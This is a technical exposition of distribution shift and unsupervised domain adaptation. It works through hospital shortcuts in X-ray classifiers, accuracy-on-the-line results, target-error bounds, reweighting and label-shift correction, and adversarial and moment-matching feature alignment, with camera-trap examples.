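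The pooled AUC of 0.931 is suspicious, because the same network scored only 0.733 on the NIH patients alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone. The pooled score is higher because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of X-rays were positive, than at the NIH, where 1.2% were. As a result, nearly three-quarters of the sick–healthy pairs in the pooled test set consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. A network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ignored the X-rays and scored each patient by the average pneumonia rate at their hospital, the AUC was still 0.861.

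They then trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal token that technicians place at the edge of the X-ray to mark left or right was a strong clue, but the network didn't need it. In a sample of NIH X-rays, almost three-quarters of the regions they examined were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Within Mount Sinai, a network also distinguished emergency department X-rays from those taken on the wards without error. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

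To find out whether a pneumonia network would use this shortcut, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 20,000 patients split evenly between the two sources. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the sources.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
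| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the disease, the better the network scored on the internal test, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. The Indiana scores are uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction, so it is less clear that they fell. This is still much better evidence than a heat map, because Zech and colleagues varied how useful the shortcut was and found that the internal score changed with it.

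In the ordinary comparisons between hospitals, the fall in accuracy has more possible causes. Many of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays also counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Changing the images would not remove this difference in labelling rules.

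Performance can also drop without a change of institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the collection it was developed on, from February 2020 to February 2021, and 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution that extended to January 2022. The drop suggests that even local test results can become outdated, though it doesn't measure how the network would perform at another hospital.

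### Accuracy on the line

The classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested lost many points on ImageNetV2 but mostly kept their order. AlexNet was 64th on both tests. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same regularity across other changes of data, using more than 3,000 models that ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks. They plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy and often found that the points lay close to a line:

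Φ⁻¹(acc_T) = a · Φ⁻¹(acc_S) + b

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Applying its inverse stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% is a larger change than going from 50% to 51%. R² measures the fit as the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

| Training data and new test | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, re-collected pictures (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
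| ImageNet, ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, new cameras (networks pre-trained on ImageNet) | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, new cameras (networks trained from scratch) | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10, the same pictures with random noise added | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, its training time or the number of labelled source images moved it along the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy, but not off it. More labelled source images would then improve target accuracy, but only by the amount that the line gives for the increase in source accuracy.

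Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose every picture has a difficulty τ, every classifier has a skill s, and the classifier gets the picture right with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulty in a test set is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

so Φ⁻¹ of the accuracy is a linear function of s on any test set. Two linear functions of the same skill are linear functions of each other, which gives the line. If the new pictures are harder by an amount that makes a = 1 and b = −0.5, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 87%, and one with 80% falls to about 63%. The better one loses fewer points although the shift is the same for both. Recht and colleagues do not claim that this is the true explanation.

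The line supports using a held-out score to choose between models, at least when their scores are far apart. Models with close scores can still change order. For example, the top model on ImageNet came third on ImageNetV2, and the fourth came first. The held-out score alone is not enough to predict how accurate the chosen model will be, because that also depends on a and b, which differ from one shift to the next and can only be fitted with labelled target images. With a = 1, a model that scores 90% on source images would score 88% in the new setting if b were −0.1 and 61% if b were −1, and the order of the models would be the same in both cases. Anyone without target labels needs another way to estimate accuracy, such as measuring how often different models agree on the unlabelled images.

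### Where the ranking breaks down

Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, used for tumour detection. The images differ between hospitals mainly in how the laboratories stain and scan the tissue. Miller and colleagues found no usable linear relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy at a new hospital. Among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%, so the in-distribution score was almost no help in choosing a model for that hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and neither did pre-training on ImageNet, but strongly distorting the training images reduced it.

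Random noise is another exception, which Miller and colleagues partly explain. They analyse two classes whose features are normally distributed around the means μ and −μ. In the target domain, the mean becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread grows by a factor γ. For linear classifiers, they prove that the accuracies lie near a line with slope α/γ, and that the deviation from it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of features d grows. This is because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the direction a classifier relies on, so the random part of the shift hardly affects any of the classifiers.

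The first of the proof's two conditions is that features vary equally in all directions, or at least that the shift changes all the variation in proportion. Natural images vary much more in some directions than in others, and ordinary noise adds the same amount of variation to each. When Miller and colleagues replaced this noise with noise that had the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

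The second condition is that the direction of the shift is independent of the classifiers. Miller and colleagues note that the line can disappear if an adversary picks the direction after seeing the models. A shortcut could have a similar effect without an adversary. If some models rely on the stream bank and others on the ocelot, moving to a site without ocelots at the stream hurts only the first group, which may have the higher held-out scores. The clean lines on other collections suggest that models trained in the usual way on the same pictures tend to rely on similar cues. Counting on this would be risky when choosing an adaptation method, because that involves comparing models trained in different ways.

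### Pre-training on web pictures

Most classifiers for specialised tasks now start from a network already trained on a large general collection of images. This usually raises accuracy, but the question for a new setting is whether target accuracy rises by more than the line predicts from benchmark accuracy. Researchers call that surplus *effective robustness*.

Miller and colleagues found that the effect of pre-training on the relationship between accuracy inside and outside the benchmark depends on the task. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images did better on both tests, but their accuracies stayed on the same line as those of networks trained from scratch. For camera traps, the pre-trained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet could help with a camera placed at an unfamiliar angle because it shows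 animals and objects from many angles, whereas all satellite images look straight down. Pre-training does not eliminate the drop in accuracy outside the benchmark, since the networks that Beery and colleagues and Zech and colleagues tested had all been pre-trained on ImageNet.

Fine-tuning may cause part of the drop in accuracy, because the network learns patterns specific to the source data. Miller and colleagues tested this by applying ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 without training them on it, which is possible because ImageNet contains the same classes. These networks lost less accuracy on the re-collected pictures than the linear trend predicted, but they still lost some. So part of the usual drop seems to come from training on the source data, and part from the new pictures being harder for current networks, although people do about equally well on both sets.

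CLIP, the network pre-trained on captioned web pictures, can also classify without fine-tuning. Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models this way on CIFAR-10.2, and both were only slightly above the ordinary line and below the ImageNet networks used in the same way. Training a new final layer on CLIP's features brought the results closer to the line. They also cite concurrent work in which pre-trained models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness as fine-tuning continued. An agency that fine-tunes a web-pre-trained network on images from its old cameras may therefore lose part of the advantage it hoped for.

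Two models on one small benchmark can't settle how robust CLIP is in general. A collection of captioned pictures from all over the web may also already contain many that resemble the "new" test set. In that case, the network has trained on the domain and has not learned to cope with an unfamiliar one. The theory of Miller and colleagues allows for this: pre-training data can carry information about the direction of the shift, and models trained on it can then lie above the line. Broad data may also help by breaking the link between objects and their usual backgrounds, and a high score alone does not distinguish between these two explanations. A cleaner test would remove the pictures that resemble the test set, retrain the network and measure how much of the advantage remains.

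Barbu and colleagues took two precautions to keep ObjectNet's test pictures out of training sets. They put a red border one pixel wide around every picture so that copies can be recognised, and their licence forbids training on the pictures. Neither precaution stops a training set from including similar photographs from other sources, such as photographs of chairs lying on their sides.

The distinction matters to an agency or a hospital because the web may have few images like its own. A network that does well on sketches because it was trained on millions of them may still do poorly on night pictures from a new infrared camera.

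## What unlabelled target images can determine, and when reweighting is enough

Unlabelled images from new cameras reveal P_T(x), the distribution of images the classifier will be used on, but they do not by themselves determine P_T(y|x), the probability of each species given the image.

### Two target domains with the same images

Suppose every fox at the old cameras had a dark coat and every coyote a pale one. At the new cameras, 40% of the pictures show animals with a medium-grey coat, which appears nowhere in the source pictures. These animals could all be foxes or all be coyotes, so there are two possible target domains with exactly the same images, differing only in the labels of the grey animals.

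An adaptation method receives the same input in both cases, so it returns the same classifier. Every grey animal that this classifier labels correctly in one domain is labelled incorrectly in the other. Its errors on grey animals in the two domains therefore add up to 40% of the target pictures, so in at least one domain it gets 20% or more of the pictures wrong. More unlabelled pictures or a larger network would not change this. One labelled picture of a grey animal would show which of the two domains the pictures come from.

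Assuming covariate shift does not help. The grey animals have no source label to carry over, so both possible domains satisfy the assumption.

Foxes and coyotes differ in more than their coats, so a classifier could reasonably go by the ears and muzzle. But this still assumes something about the labels, namely that animals with the same ears and muzzle belong to the same species at both sites. Every adaptation method needs some assumption of this kind. One of the error bounds in Kouw and Loog's review simply assumes that the classifier makes few errors on the part of the target domain where the source data are uninformative.

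### A bound on the target error

Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, set out a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010. It applies to problems with two classes. Let H be the set of classifiers that the learning algorithm can choose from, such as all linear classifiers on a fixed list of features. Then every classifier h in H satisfies

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ

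Here err_S(h) and err_T(h) are the probabilities that h mislabels a source image and a target image. The H-delta-H divergence, d_HΔH, measures how differently pairs of classifiers behave in the two domains:

d_HΔH = 2 · max |P_S(g ≠ g′) − P_T(g ≠ g′)|

The maximum is over all pairs g, g′ in H, and P_S(g ≠ g′) is the share of source images on which the two classifiers disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest value of err_S + err_T that any single classifier in H achieves, and h* is the classifier that achieves it.

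The proof compares h with h*. If h mislabels a target image, then either h* mislabels it too or the two classifiers disagree about it. So err_T(h) is at most err_T(h*) plus the share of target images on which they disagree. By the definition of the divergence, that share exceeds the corresponding share of source images by at most ½ d_HΔH. The two classifiers can disagree on a source image only if one of them is wrong, so the source share is at most err_S(h) + err_S(h*). Therefore err_T(h) is at most err_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ, where λ = err_S(h*) + err_T(h*).

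In the earlier example, one classifier used only the background and the other used only the animal, and their mistakes were independent. At the new site, foxes live in scrub.

| | Old cameras | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Background classifier is wrong | 5% | 90% |
| Animal classifier is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| The two disagree | 14% | 82% |

If H contains only these two classifiers, half the divergence is 0.82 − 0.14 = 0.68. The animal classifier has the lower combined error, so λ = 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The bound for the background classifier is 0.05 + 0.68 + 0.20 = 0.93, close to its true target error of 0.90. The bound for the animal classifier is 0.10 + 0.68 + 0.20 = 0.98, far above its true target error of 0.10.

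The bound holds for both classifiers but ranks them in the wrong order. The divergence and λ are the same for every h in H, so the bounds differ only in the source error, which is lower for the background classifier. A large divergence is a reason to distrust the ranking from held-out data, but it doesn't provide a better one.

### Estimating the divergence

Unlabelled images are enough to estimate the divergence. Redko and colleagues explain that this amounts to training a classifier to tell source images from target images, using only rules of the form "g and g′ disagree". If e_S and e_T are the shares of source and target images that the best such rule assigns to the wrong domain, the estimate is

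d_HΔH ≈ 2(1 − e_S − e_T)

The divergence is zero if no rule separates the domains better than chance, and 2 if a rule separates them perfectly. When it is 2, the bound permits any target error, because half the divergence is already 1.

The divergence depends on H as well as on the images. Redko and colleagues show two mixed clouds of points that a linear classifier cannot separate but a more flexible one separates fairly well, so the divergence between the same two domains is near zero for the linear class and much larger for the more flexible one. If H is a class of networks flexible enough to recognise the hospital from an X-ray, as Zech and colleagues' network did, half the divergence is close to 1. A less flexible class would give a smaller divergence, but it may contain no classifier that detects pneumonia well at both hospitals, in which case λ is large.

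With a finite number of images the bound also gains a term for sampling error. If each domain supplies m unlabelled images, and the bound is to hold with probability 1 − δ, this term is

4 √[ (2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ]

V is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on 512 features, V is 513. With 10,000 images from each domain, the term is about 4, although no error rate can exceed 1. Getting it below 0.1 would take roughly 30 million images from each domain. So the bound is more useful for seeing what the target error depends on than for computing a guarantee.

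### Why λ needs target labels

λ includes the target error of h*, and unlabelled images do not even narrow it down. Suppose H contains only classifiers that look at the background. At the old cameras half the pictures show scrub and half show woodland, and the background matches the species 95% of the time. Two new sites have the same half-and-half mix. At the first, the match is still 95%, so the background rule has a combined error of 5% + 5% and λ is 0.10. At the second, the match is 10%, and even the best background classifier has a combined error of 5% + 90%, so λ is 0.95. The divergence is zero at both sites, because the backgrounds have the same frequencies everywhere.

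Redko and colleagues call λ the nonestimable term, and most of the bounds in their survey contain something like it. A modest number of labelled target images would give an upper limit on λ, because λ is no larger than the sum of any one classifier's source and target errors. If an agency labels 300 new pictures and finds that a model has 5% error on the old pictures and 8% on the new ones, λ is at most about 0.13, subject to sampling error.

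### Two impossibility theorems

Redko and colleagues report two theorems by Ben-David and colleagues showing that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either of the bound's two terms besides the source error.

By the first theorem, covariate shift and a small λ are not enough to guarantee successful adaptation. However small λ must be, there are a source domain and a set of target images for which every adaptation method has some labelling that makes it fail: with probability at least one half, it returns a classifier that is wrong on at least half of the target images. This holds for any number of source and target images.

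The grey animals show why. Let H contain classifiers that call an animal a fox if its coat is darker than some threshold and a coyote otherwise, and suppose now that all the target animals are grey. If they are foxes, a threshold slightly paler than grey is right in both domains, and if they are coyotes, a slightly darker one is. λ is zero and covariate shift holds in both cases, but no method can tell which threshold to use. The divergence is large because the target images lie where the source has none.

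The second theorem shows that covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough either. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line that alternate between source and target. Suppose there are 100 of each, starting with a target point. Every source point has label 0 and every target point has label 1. The classifiers are again thresholds, which assign 1 below the threshold and 0 above it.

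Two thresholds disagree exactly on the points between them. Because source and target points alternate, any stretch of the line holds nearly equal numbers of each, so half the divergence is only 0.01. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both domains. But a threshold that classifies all the source points correctly must lie near the bottom of the line, where it misclassifies at least 99 of the 100 target points, and the lowest combined error of any threshold is 0.99.

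Real labels don't alternate like this, but the example shows how weak the covariate shift assumption is for photographs. It requires only that identical images have identical labels. Two camera-trap pictures are hardly ever identical pixel for pixel, so the assumption can hold even when similar images have different labels.

When the divergence and λ are both small, a model that does well on the source images also does well on the target images, and Redko and colleagues point out that the assumption of covariate shift is then redundant. This is true even of a model trained only on the source, so adaptation has room to help when at least one of the two terms is large. An adaptation method can reweight the source images to resemble the target images, or it can change the features. Changing the features may lower the divergence but raise λ, and a lower bound on the error applies when the class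 frequencies differ between source and target.

### Weighting source images under covariate shift

Weighting suits a target domain that contains the same kinds of image as the source in different proportions. Kouw and Loog's review starts from the observation that an average over the target domain is also a weighted average over the source domain:

err_T(h) = Σ P_T(x, y) · 1[h(x) ≠ y] = Σ P_S(x, y) · (P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y)) · 1[h(x) ≠ y]

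Under covariate shift P(y|x) is the same above and below the fraction line and cancels. The weight that remains is

w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x)

This ratio involves no labels, so unlabelled target images are enough to estimate it. Reweighting also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of image in the target must occur in the source, because otherwise the ratio's denominator is zero.

Suppose 10% of the old pictures are infrared and 90% are ordinary flash pictures, while at the new sites 60% are infrared. Each infrared picture gets a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each flash picture gets a weight of 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44. If the classifier gets 30% of infrared pictures and 5% of flash pictures wrong, its source error is 7.5%. The weighted source error is 0.1 × 6 × 30% + 0.9 × 0.44 × 5% = 20%, which equals the error at the new sites. The agency can use the same weights in the training loss, so that mistakes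 on infrared pictures count for more.

Training with weights changes the classifier only if the classifier has to trade some errors against others. Redko and colleagues describe such a case, with three points on a line. The outer two have label 1 and the middle one has label 0, so a linear classifier, which can make only one cut, can't get all three right. The source contains all three points equally often, while the target contains only the middle point and one of the outer ones. Unlabelled target images show which outer point is absent. Its weight drops to zero, and a single cut then separates the other two. Without target images, the learner has to guess which outer point to separate from the middle one, however many labelled source images it has.

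Reweighting may achieve little for a large network that fits every source image perfectly by memorising the exceptions. Its training loss is zero whatever weights the images are given, so the weights no longer favour one such network over another. Under covariate shift this need not matter, because the ideal classifier is the same in both domains.

Weighting can also make a good classifier useless when the covariate shift assumption fails. Redko and colleagues discuss a pair of examples on the interval from 0 to 1, again with thresholds that assign 1 below and 0 above. In the source, points from 0.7 to 0.9 have label 0 and all others have label 1. The target contains only points from 0.9 to 1. The best unweighted threshold is 0.7, which misclassifies 10% of the source and all of the target. Weighting removes everything below 0.9, which moves the threshold to 1 and brings the target error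 to zero. If the target labels are reversed, the unweighted threshold classifies every target point correctly and the weighted one gets them all wrong. The unlabelled target data are the same in both cases, so only the assumption of covariate shift justifies the weighting.

### Estimating the weights, and why images make them unstable

Nobody knows P_S(x) or P_T(x) for photographs, but the weights require only their ratio, and a classifier can estimate that. The agency pools n source images with m target images and trains a network to predict which domain each came from. Let c(x) be the network's probability that image x is from the target. If this probability is accurate, Bayes' rule gives

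w(x) = (n/m) · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

With equal numbers of images from each domain, a source image with c = 0.5 gets a weight of 1 and one with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 4. The weight is very sensitive to errors in the network's output when c is near 1. Changing c from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the weight, from 49 to 99.

When a few weights are very large, the weighted average depends heavily on a few images. A common measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². In the infrared example, 10,000 source images are equivalent to about 2,650 unweighted ones, which is tolerable. If instead ten images have a weight of 500 and the other 9,990 have a weight of 0.5, the effective sample size is 40. Kouw and Loog (2017), in *Target contrastive pessimistic risk for robust domain adaptation*, describe this failure for kernel mean matching, a popular method that chooses weights to make the average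 features of source and target agree. When target images lie outside the range of the source, a few source images receive very large weights and the rest receive weights near zero.

Photographs from different places almost always produce this situation, because every cue that lets a network recognise their source pushes c(x) towards 0 or 1. The ratio P_T(x)/P_S(x) reflects all these differences, including those unrelated to the label. Strictly speaking, no picture from an old camera could have come from a new one, because the background is different, so the two sets of images do not overlap and the weights do not exist.

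Redko and colleagues cite a theorem by Ben-David and Urner that puts a number on the difficulty. Suppose the source covers all possible images, half of them with label 1 and half with label 0, while the target contains only one of these halves. All target images then have the same label, and one labelled target image would reveal it. If the labels are scattered arbitrarily, however, unlabelled images help only when the same image turns up in both samples. A method that should reach an error of at most ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, needs at least

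√[ (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N ]

images in total, where N is the number of possible images. For black-and-white pictures of 8 × 8 pixels and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 3.3 billion.

Similar images in real collections usually have the same label. A second theorem accounts for this by assuming that labels change only gradually from one image to the next, but the number of images it requires still grows exponentially with the number of features. For 20 features and a limit of 3 on how fast the label may change, it requires about 800,000 images. These are worst cases, and a real problem can be much easier, but they are still a good reason not to estimate a ratio over whole images or hundreds of features.

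One can calculate weights from a few properties known to matter, such as the type of flash or the time of day. This makes the weights stable but requires the stronger assumption that covariate shift holds for those properties alone. Infrared pictures from the new sites must then be like infrared pictures from the old ones, with the same species in the same proportions. One can also cap the weights to limit the influence of any single picture, but the weighted average then no longer equals the target error.

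### Correcting for label shift

Label shift is much easier to correct, because the unknowns are a handful of class frequencies and not a function over all images.

Take a classifier that flags pictures of ocelots. On held-out source pictures it flags 90% of those that contain an ocelot and 20% of those that do not. At the new site it flags 34% of all pictures. If p is the share of pictures there that contain an ocelot, and label shift is the only change, the two rates still hold, so

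0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.34

This gives 0.7p = 0.14, or p = 0.2. If half the source pictures contain an ocelot, each of those gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and each of the others gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

The agency can retrain with these weights or use them to correct the existing model's output by Bayes' rule, as with the blurred coyote or fox. If the model gives a picture a 60% probability of containing an ocelot, the correction lowers that to 27%, and the model no longer flags the picture.

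With K classes, the same reasoning gives K equations:

Σ_j P_S(h(x) = i, y = j) · w_j = P_T(h(x) = i)

The left side comes from the confusion matrix, the table of predicted against true labels on held-out source pictures. The right side is the share of target pictures that the classifier assigns to class i. Solving for w_j gives the weight of each class.

The classifier need not be accurate for this, as long as its flagging rate differs between the classes. In the example the difference is 70 percentage points, so a one-point error in the 34% becomes a 1.4-point error in p. With 1,000 target pictures, the standard error of p is about two points if the source rates are exact. If the classifier had flagged 55% of ocelot pictures and 45% of the others, a one-point error would become a ten-point error. With many species, some of them rare, several rows of the confusion matrix may be nearly alike,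 which makes the solution unreliable in the same way.

A change in the images is a more serious danger. Suppose the new site has no ocelots, but its camera produces grainy pictures that raise the false alarm rate from 20% to 34%. The classifier again flags 34% of the pictures, so the equation is unchanged and the method again reports that 20% of them contain an ocelot. The agency would record ocelots where there are none, and the weights would make the model more likely to keep reporting them.

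The calculation does not reveal this, because any flagged share between 20% and 90% gives a possible value of p. Only a share outside that range would show that something besides the class frequencies has changed. One could also check whether the distribution of the classifier's scores on the target pictures is a mixture of its distributions for source pictures with and without ocelots. This would catch some changes, but not one in which the new false alarms get the same scores as real ocelots.

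The two changes can easily occur together, as they did in Zech and colleagues' X-rays. Mount Sinai and the NIH differed in their pneumonia rates, which this correction is meant to handle, but also in their images and labelling rules, so there was no reason to expect a network's hit rate and false-alarm rate to be the same at both.

### When the source lacks a whole group

Reweighting can give a rare group more influence, but it can't help a group with no source images. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*. Their main example is Waterbirds, a dataset that combines two kinds of bird with two kinds of background. They remove all waterbirds on water from the source and keep them in the target. Every source image with a water background then shows a landbird, so a model that uses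 the background will classify waterbirds on water as landbirds.

Their method makes two assumptions that ordinary UDA does not. First, the background of every target picture is known, although the kind of bird need not be. Second, pictures of a given kind of bird on a given background look the same in both domains, so within each background only the frequencies of the birds can differ, which is label shift. The source has both kinds of bird on land, so there the method estimates their target frequencies and adjusts the probabilities much as in the ocelot example.

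On water, the source has only landbirds and the target has an unlabelled mixture. For a target picture x with a water background, Bayes' rule gives

P_T(landbird | x, water) = s · P(x | landbird, water) / P_T(x | water)

where s is the share of landbirds among the target's water pictures. A source-versus-target classifier, trained on water pictures only, estimates the ratio on the right. In one of Ying and colleagues' settings, 70% of the landbirds on water are in the source, which leaves s at about 0.32. A picture that is equally common among the source's landbirds on water and among the target's water pictures then has a 32% probability of showing a landbird. One that is three times as common in the first group has a probability of about 97%. The method thus recognises waterbirds on water as the pictures that known landbirds do not account for.

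Determining s also requires that some pictures could show a landbird on water but not a waterbird on water. The ratio reaches its maximum, 1/s, on these pictures, which gives s. Without such pictures, the problem of the two target domains returns, because some of the birds that look like landbirds could be waterbirds.

Ying and colleagues tested the method on the 11,788 pictures of Waterbirds, with features from two networks pre-trained on ImageNet. They varied the number of source pictures from each remaining group and repeated every setting 50 times. In most settings, the method had higher accuracy and F1 scores than two simple baselines, the source-only model and one that corrected for label shift but ignored the background. The advantage was clearest when most landbirds on water were in the source. When either kind of bird on land was very rare in one domain, the method sometimes did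 worse than both baselines. The stronger pre-trained network improved the baselines most, so better features may remove part of the problem the method addresses.

The experiment does not test the main assumption, because Ying and colleagues divided each group of pictures between source and target themselves, which ensured that a landbird on water looks the same in both. They argue that a hospital does not systematically alter how a disease looks in patients of a given age or sex, so the assumption is also plausible for two hospitals. Zech and colleagues' results count against this, because no network could have identified the hospital almost perfectly if X-rays of comparable patients looked the same at both.

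Camera traps present two more obstacles. Both domains must have the same background categories, so each new camera would have to fit a coarse class such as "water" or "land". Ying and colleagues leave new backgrounds to future work. Their method also needs (n_y − 2) · n_a + 1 conditions like the one that determines s, where n_y is the number of labels and n_a the number of backgrounds. Two bird classes and two backgrounds require one condition, but the 182 labels of the WILDS camera-trap data would require 361 even with only two backgrounds.

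### Changing the model only when no labelling makes it worse

Any of these corrections can make a classifier worse, and Kouw and Loog list several papers in which adapted models performed worse than the source-only model. Their own method assumes nothing about how the domains are related. It starts from the source-only model h_S and changes it only if the change lowers the loss under every possible labelling of the target images.

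Let z_1, …, z_m be the target images and q_1, …, q_m a hypothetical labelling of them. The method chooses the classifier h that solves

min_h max_q (1/m) Σ [ ℓ(h(z_j), q_j) − ℓ(h_S(z_j), q_j) ]

The inner maximum is the largest value, over the possible labellings, of the loss of h minus the loss of h_S. Choosing h = h_S makes this difference zero for every labelling, so the best h has a maximum of zero or less. The true labelling is one of the possible labellings, so the best h has a loss on these target images of at most that of h_S.

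It may seem surprising that any change could be an improvement under every labelling. Take a least-squares classifier, which predicts a number and pays the squared distance to the label, 0 or 1. Suppose h_S predicts 1.3 for some image. Lowering this to 1 reduces the loss from 0.09 to 0 if the label is 1, and from 1.69 to 1 if the label is 0. If h_S had predicted 0.7, a change in either direction would raise the loss under one of the labels, and the method would leave the prediction alone. (In a linear model all predictions depend on the same few parameters, so the actual calculation considers all the images together.)

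In this example the predicted class is 1 both before and after the change. The guarantee covers the squared loss, which can fall while accuracy stays the same or even drops. It also covers only the target images that the method used, so it applies to last month's memory cards but not to next month's. Kouw and Loog prove that their optimisation reaches a solution when the loss and the set of classifiers are both convex. That includes training a linear final layer on fixed features, but not training a whole network.

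Kouw and Loog report that the method did about as well as other adaptive classifiers when the source was a biased sample of the target, and better when the domains differed in more general ways. Two related methods are each less conservative in one respect. One assumes covariate shift but guards against the worst-case errors in the estimated weights. Kouw and Loog say such errors can disrupt the classifier's training. The other considers only labellings that match certain statistics of the source data, and loses predictive power where the source has few images.

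For the grey animals, the pessimistic method would have no basis for choosing "fox" over "coyote", so it would mostly keep the source-only model's predictions. This avoids making them worse, but if the source-only model labels every grey fox a coyote, the adapted model will probably do so too.

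## Making source and target images look alike to the classifier

Reweighting fails for photographs because almost every picture contains something that reveals its origin. Alignment methods instead change the features so that the camera or scanner can no longer be identified from them. The upper bound on the target error suggests this approach, because training can lower the source error and the divergence, though not λ. Wilson and Cook (2018) report in *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* that most of the recent methods at that time aligned features.

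### Domain-adversarial training

The best-known alignment method is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Ganin and colleagues published in 2016. An ordinary classifier has two parts, a *feature extractor* φ and a *label head* f. DANN adds a *domain head* c, which takes the same features as the label head and estimates the probability that the image came from the target domain.

With n labelled source images x_i and m target images x′_j, the two heads have the losses

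L_label = −(1/n) Σ log f(y_i | φ(x_i))

L_domain = −(1/n) Σ log(1 − c(φ(x_i))) − (1/m) Σ log c(φ(x′_j))

L_domain is low when the domain head can tell where the images came from. Training looks for the solution of

min over φ and f, max over c: L_label − α · L_domain

The number α sets how much alignment counts. With α = 0 the result is the source-only model.

The domain head has to lower L_domain while the feature extractor has to raise it, but ordinary gradient descent moves all the weights in the direction that lowers a loss. Ganin and colleagues solved this with a *gradient reversal layer* between the extractor and the domain head. The layer passes the features on unchanged. When the training algorithm sends the gradient back, the layer multiplies it by −α. One training step then goes as follows:

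1. Draw, say, 32 labelled source images and 32 target images, and compute the features of all 64.
2. Compute L_label from the source images and L_domain from all the images.
3. Change the label head to lower L_label, and the domain head to lower L_domain.
4. Change the feature extractor using the gradient of L_label plus the reversed gradient of L_domain.

Suppose one feature z measures how grey a picture is, and the domain head computes the probability of "target" as 1/(1 + e^(−2z)). For a target picture with z = 1, this probability is 0.88. The derivative of the domain loss with respect to z is −0.24, so ordinary gradient descent would raise z and make the picture easier to recognise as a target. The reversed gradient lowers z instead. For a source picture with z = −1, it raises z, so the two groups move towards each other. If greyness also helps to identify ocelots, the label loss opposes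 this movement, and α sets the balance between the two losses.

When the two sets of features have the same distribution, the best possible domain head outputs 0.5 for every image, and L_domain is 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39. After training, the agency discards the domain head and uses the feature extractor and label head as its classifier.

Wilson and Cook compare this procedure with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces artificial images from random noise and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. The two networks have opposing objectives, as in DANN, but DANN's feature extractor processes real images rather than generating artificial ones.

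### Matching means, covariances and whole distributions

One can also write down a distance between the two sets of features and add it to the label loss, which avoids training a domain head. The simplest choice is the squared distance between the average features, ‖μ_S − μ_T‖². Correlation alignment (CORAL), which Sun and Saenko built into neural networks in 2016, compares the covariance matrices:

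L_CORAL = (1/4d²) · ‖C_S − C_T‖²

Here d is the number of features, C_S and C_T are the feature covariance matrices for the source and target domains, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

For fixed features one can match the means and covariances directly by transforming each source feature vector z:

z → C_T^(1/2) · C_S^(−1/2) · (z − μ_S) + μ_T

For a single feature, this is rescaling. If the feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 in the source, and mean 14 and standard deviation 6 in the target, a source value of 12 is one standard deviation above the mean and becomes 20.

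Two distributions can have the same mean and covariance and still differ. Suppose a source feature is −1 for every coyote and 1 for every fox, with equal numbers of each, while in the target the same feature follows a standard normal distribution. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, but the source has two separate groups and the target has one.

The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) detects such differences. It uses a kernel k(a, b), a measure of similarity such as exp(−‖a − b‖²/2), and compares the average similarity within each domain with the average similarity between them:

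MMD² = E k(s, s′) + E k(t, t′) − 2 E k(s, t)

In this formula, s and s′ are features of two randomly drawn source images, and t and t′ are features of two target images. If the distributions are identical, all three averages are equal and MMD² is zero. For the coyotes and foxes, it is 0.57 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.55, or about 0.04 when calculated from the unrounded averages.

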